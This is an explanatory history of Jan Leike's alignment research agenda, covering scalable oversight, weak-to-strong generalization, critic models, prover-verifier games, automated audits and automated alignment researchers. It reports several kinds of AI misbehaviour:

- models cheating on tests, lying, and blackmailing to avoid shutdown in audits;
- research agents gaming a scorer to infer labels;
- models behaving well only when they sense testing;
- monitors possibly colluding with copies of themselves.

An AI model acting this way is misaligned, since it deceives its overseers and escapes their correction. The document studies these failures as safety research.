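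Its first goal was to build the automated alignment researcher from OpenAI's 2022 plan. Leike now wanted to know within two years which techniques could align it, and to have it mostly finished within three. He told AXRP that it should take over at least 99 percent of the tasks in alignment research, because people doing the remaining 1 percent could then produce about 100 times as much.

Leike divided the techniques into those for training a system and those for checking the result. He wanted to keep the two separate because a model trained to pass a test may learn to pass it without becoming more trustworthy. For training, the team would rely on scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work, and on generalization from tasks that people can judge.

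One way to check a model was to look inside it. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain what each of about 300,000 neurons in the older GPT-2 responded to. One neuron, for example, responded to text about Canada. OpenAI then scored the explanations by how well they predicted the neurons' activity. Most were poor, but the process was automatic and could cover a whole model. Leike hoped that automated interpretability would eventually reveal signs of deception, though he thought it neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. The team would also automate the search for harmful behavior.

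Finally, it would test the checks by deliberately training deceptive models. Leike suggested giving a model a harmless secret goal, such as running a command that does nothing, and seeing whether the team's methods detected it.

RLHF had a place in this plan. Leike told AXRP that scalable oversight was "a natural continuation" of it, and in February he had made ordinary RLHF the first level of recursive reward modeling, his 2018 scheme. RLHF would train assistants to find bugs, and people would use those assistants to judge a model that writes whole codebases. If an assistant pointed out 800 of the 900 hidden bugs in the invented example above, the reviewer would only have to confirm each one, and training could remove those bugs too. Leike expected only RLHF with unaided human judges to fail.

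Leike gave some version of the plan an 85 percent chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. One of his reasons was how well RLHF had worked.

### Filan's objection

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. On AXRP, Filan raised the more specific concern that if RLHF can teach a model to write answers that merely sound good, it can also teach an assistant to write criticisms that merely sound good. People working with that assistant would then reward the next assistant for the same fault, and the process might stabilize without ever producing accurate criticism.

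Leike called this a "really important, valid concern" and said that experiments could measure it. Researchers could repeat the 2022 test with planted flaws, but have an AI system plant them. They would not need to know whether the original answer was correct, only that the altered one was worse. Filan objected that someone still had to tell a real flaw from an apparent one. Leike replied that checking a stated flaw is much easier than finding it, but conceded that he should not call the result ground truth. Such a test can expose a bad assistant, but it cannot rule out kinds of deception that nobody thought to plant. An assistant can also score too well if it recognizes altered text by traces of the change other than the flaw itself, as a listener had pointed out in February.

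Filan also asked what would be left for the automated researcher to solve, since a system that can plan, have original ideas and reason well about misalignment might already be dangerous, and making it safe might require the discoveries it was supposed to make. Leike answered that it could work on small, separate tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, without having long-term goals. He added that it could be less capable than developers might otherwise make it, since it would not have to compete with other companies' products.

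Filan said that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike replied that the instructions could include that view. People would reward a suggestion if it looked like a good direction, without waiting years to see how the project turned out. But the reward would again depend on whether research looks good to people, so the plan would work only if AI assistance made their judgment reliable enough.

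## What the experiments showed, and where Leike stood by 2026

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), which Leike coauthored, tested whether a model can learn more from flawed supervision than its supervisor knows. A small language model stood in for human supervisors. Collin Burns's team at OpenAI released the work in December 2023 and later presented it at a machine learning conference.

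### A small model teaches a large one

The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They trained the large model, called the student, on those labels. Then they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling it could reach with perfect supervision. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

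PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of the test questions right, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as the ceiling model despite the supervisor's mistakes.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from training on text. A model that can write complicated code probably has some ability to tell whether code does what the user asked, and the supervisor's labels only have to bring out that ability. The risk is that the student instead learns to predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw some of this, since students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

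The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining, the initial training on text, as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. When the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, PGR was only about 0.25, but it rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also reinforced the student's own confident answers. Results on chess puzzles were mixed.

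The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF. The PGR on this task was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. In the example above, a PGR of 0.1 would leave the student at 62 percent. Extra training on the conversations, without the human ratings, raised the PGR by between 0.1 and 0.2.

In his July 2024 talk, Leike said that reward modeling was the task he really cared about. He called the poor result "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale". He argued that people will become weak supervisors once models are smarter than them. If human labels then work no better than the small models' labels did, training will bring out little of what the models being trained can do. He added that people differ from small models, so this was an argument by analogy, not a proof.

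In 2023 Leike had argued that a policy would learn to exploit whatever its reviewers missed. Burns and colleagues trained reward models but no policies, so their evidence concerns a different failure. They also warned that their setup might be easier than the real problem. Future models will have learned from human writing how people judge things and could copy human errors very well, while GPT-4 had not learned small models' judgments in this way. GPT-4's training data also probably covered many of the test topics, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text.

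### Leike's budget for superhuman models

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post from December 2023, Leike explained how the new method fitted his plans. Scalable oversight improves the labels, and weak-to-strong training makes better use of them. For example, people could compare answers with help from AI assistants, and developers could then train their strongest model on these comparisons as a reward model. He noted that his team had not yet studied how well such a reward model would hold up when a policy was trained against it.

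He still did not want to rely on generalization alone. On tasks that people cannot check, that would mean taking a "leap of faith", and he was "not a fan". A superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking that leap, and this would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He preferred to use generalization as one check among many. Researchers could compare a model's claims with its explanations elsewhere, with the answers of a copy trained on human labels, and with what they found inside the network. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each new check would make it harder to lie successfully.

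Leike also made a rough estimate of how far these methods had to reach. He wanted to align models up to four orders of magnitude of pretraining compute beyond human level, or 10,000 times. He put superintelligence at more than ten orders of magnitude and left that problem to the automated alignment researcher. The four could come from:

- one from simple weak-to-strong training;
- one or two from the fact that judging work is easier than doing it;
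- the remaining one or two from scalable oversight or other techniques.

His team had seen a gap of two to three orders of magnitude between the answers that InstructGPT's contractors could write and those they could judge, so the second figure was cautious. The first figure was harder to justify, because reward models had recovered so little even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Leike called the total an educated guess with a large margin of error. He also pointed out that models are much better than people at some things and worse at others. A model that matched human researchers at every part of their job might be far ahead of them at most of it, and more than four orders of magnitude away.

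Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 after what he described as a long disagreement with its leadership about the company's core priorities. He said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in June he repeated that RLHF "won't scale well".

### Two tests of oversight

That summer OpenAI published two experiments on scalable oversight that Leike had worked on before he left. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the first, in which researchers trained a GPT-4 model to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers used RLHF to train the critic on these rankings.

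Inserting bugs partly addressed Filan's worry that an assistant trained on human approval would learn to write criticisms that merely sound good. A contractor who knew where the bug was could check whether a critique had found it.

The critic caught far more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a larger model without this training would need about 30 times the pretraining compute to match it. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63 percent of the time. But the critic reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews removed some of these and found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone.

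A critic helps RLHF only if people judge code more accurately with it, since a reviewer who believes a false alarm will reject a good program. In the July talk, Leike described a direct test in which people had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. They did better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been noise, and he called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He hoped that a stronger critic would settle the question.

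The other experiment aimed to make the work itself easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school math problems. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes as this training went on. Training with a reward that is always right can therefore still make a model's work harder for people to supervise.

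Kirchner and colleagues then trained models in a kind of game. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" prover and with incorrect ones when it played the "sneaky" prover. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

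Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, even though the game had used only the small verifier's judgments and the known answers. The final solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax". Leike thought it had been a mistake to make the model think in the same text that the verifier had to read. Letting it think first and then write up a clear solution might reduce the tax, but his team had not tried this.

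Leike had not expected training against a small model to help people at all, and the result made him more enthusiastic about using small models in place of human judges in oversight experiments. But the problems were so easy that they were hard for people only under a time limit, and the training required an answer key. The game also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover or 10,000 times smaller, although the researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

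Leike presented all this work as progress on elicitation, which means getting a model to use all its ability on a task. In the talk he made the "bold claim" that solving elicitation would also go a long way toward solving deception. He argued that if sabotage is easier to detect than to commit, a monitor using its full ability should catch an agent of similar size, and that a model putting all its ability into its task has none left for plotting. He conceded that a model might almost always behave well and wait for a rare opportunity, but argued that it would still have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether to act. That effort might be too small for anyone to notice. His argument about monitors also depends on the monitor trying to catch the agent, which is not certain if the two are copies of the same model.

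### Alignment "on easy mode"

Leike was less confident for a while in 2025, when AI companies were using far more reinforcement learning to make models reason and act on their own. Some of the first results were alarming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of these early models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a worried internal memo at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post of January 22, 2026, he said the memo "didn't age well" and that he was now more optimistic about alignment than ever.

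His main evidence came from automated audits, in which an AI auditor puts a model into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better in these audits than the Claude models released in May. Leike's main lesson was that "simple interventions are very effective". To stop the blackmail and similar behavior, Anthropic had added some example answers, some reinforcement learning prompts and some artificial data for its reward models. The rate of such behavior fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there.

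Leike called the audits very imperfect. A model may behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. But when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and behaved better. Leike's best guess was that awareness of testing explained only a small part of the progress.

Leike said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. Researchers relied on this to write training data, study transcripts and measure progress. Once models did things that people could not follow, he expected the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody could look at or fully trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it remained unsolved. Anthropic's oversight researchers had spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear answer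 to check against, and had made little progress. They did not really know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels did not benefit from reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning did not help.

Alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, but Leike thought the automated researcher was "in sight". Researchers could already measure progress in several areas, for example with PGR and automated audits. Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and had passed the team's brainstorming interview for job candidates. If the models lacked research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, they could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked.

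A commenter on the post objected that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model might all make the same mistake, with no independent group to notice it. People also can't check the fuzzy judgments separately, because even a routine coding task involves dozens of them, such as which results to plot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests testing whether agents can combine evidence from related subtasks correctly, and whether they can pick up a finished research project from its notes and code and continue it as well as people did.

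Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, agreed with Leike about the models of the day but was more pessimistic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025 after comments from Leike and others, he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. Both men told the news site Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the hard part would be systems smarter than people. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Fortune (2026). In his January post, Leike relies on the automated researcher to find such a plan.

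### How good are the automated researchers?

In April 2026 Leike and his colleagues tested part of that idea on weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a small model, a larger one and a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, similar to the data on which the 2023 students had done badly. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

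That does not overturn Leike's 2024 reading of the evidence. The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so they could tune their methods to the test. Their best method did carry over to new data, with a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

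The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One way was to change a single answer and work out the correct label from whether the score went up. Anthropic could detect and disqualify such entries, and did, because people could still understand what the agents had done.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten common faults, including deception and flattery. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the faults out of small open models. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, who could try about 150 methods and keep the best,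 while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, and said that work depending on human judgment would be harder to supervise.

Judging research proposals is work of that kind. Leike suggested that models could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked, but this is less useful when no experiment can show which ideas worked, because someone then has to judge the ideas themselves. In *TASTE*, an August 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Baig, Joren and Benton examined whether AI models can judge ideas for safety research.

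Skill at choosing experiments is easier to measure, because the results show whether the choices were good. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to match a human expert's score. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and about every three months after that. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and supplied the scores. An automated alignment researcher would also have to decide which problems matter, and people would have to decide whether to believe its answers.

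In his October 2026 post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz noted that the evaluation group METR had also questioned the methodology of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models. He wrote that Anthropic looks very good to people who think the problems of AI safety are difficult but solvable with its approaches. If the problems are much harder than that, he thought the outlook was grim for everyone.
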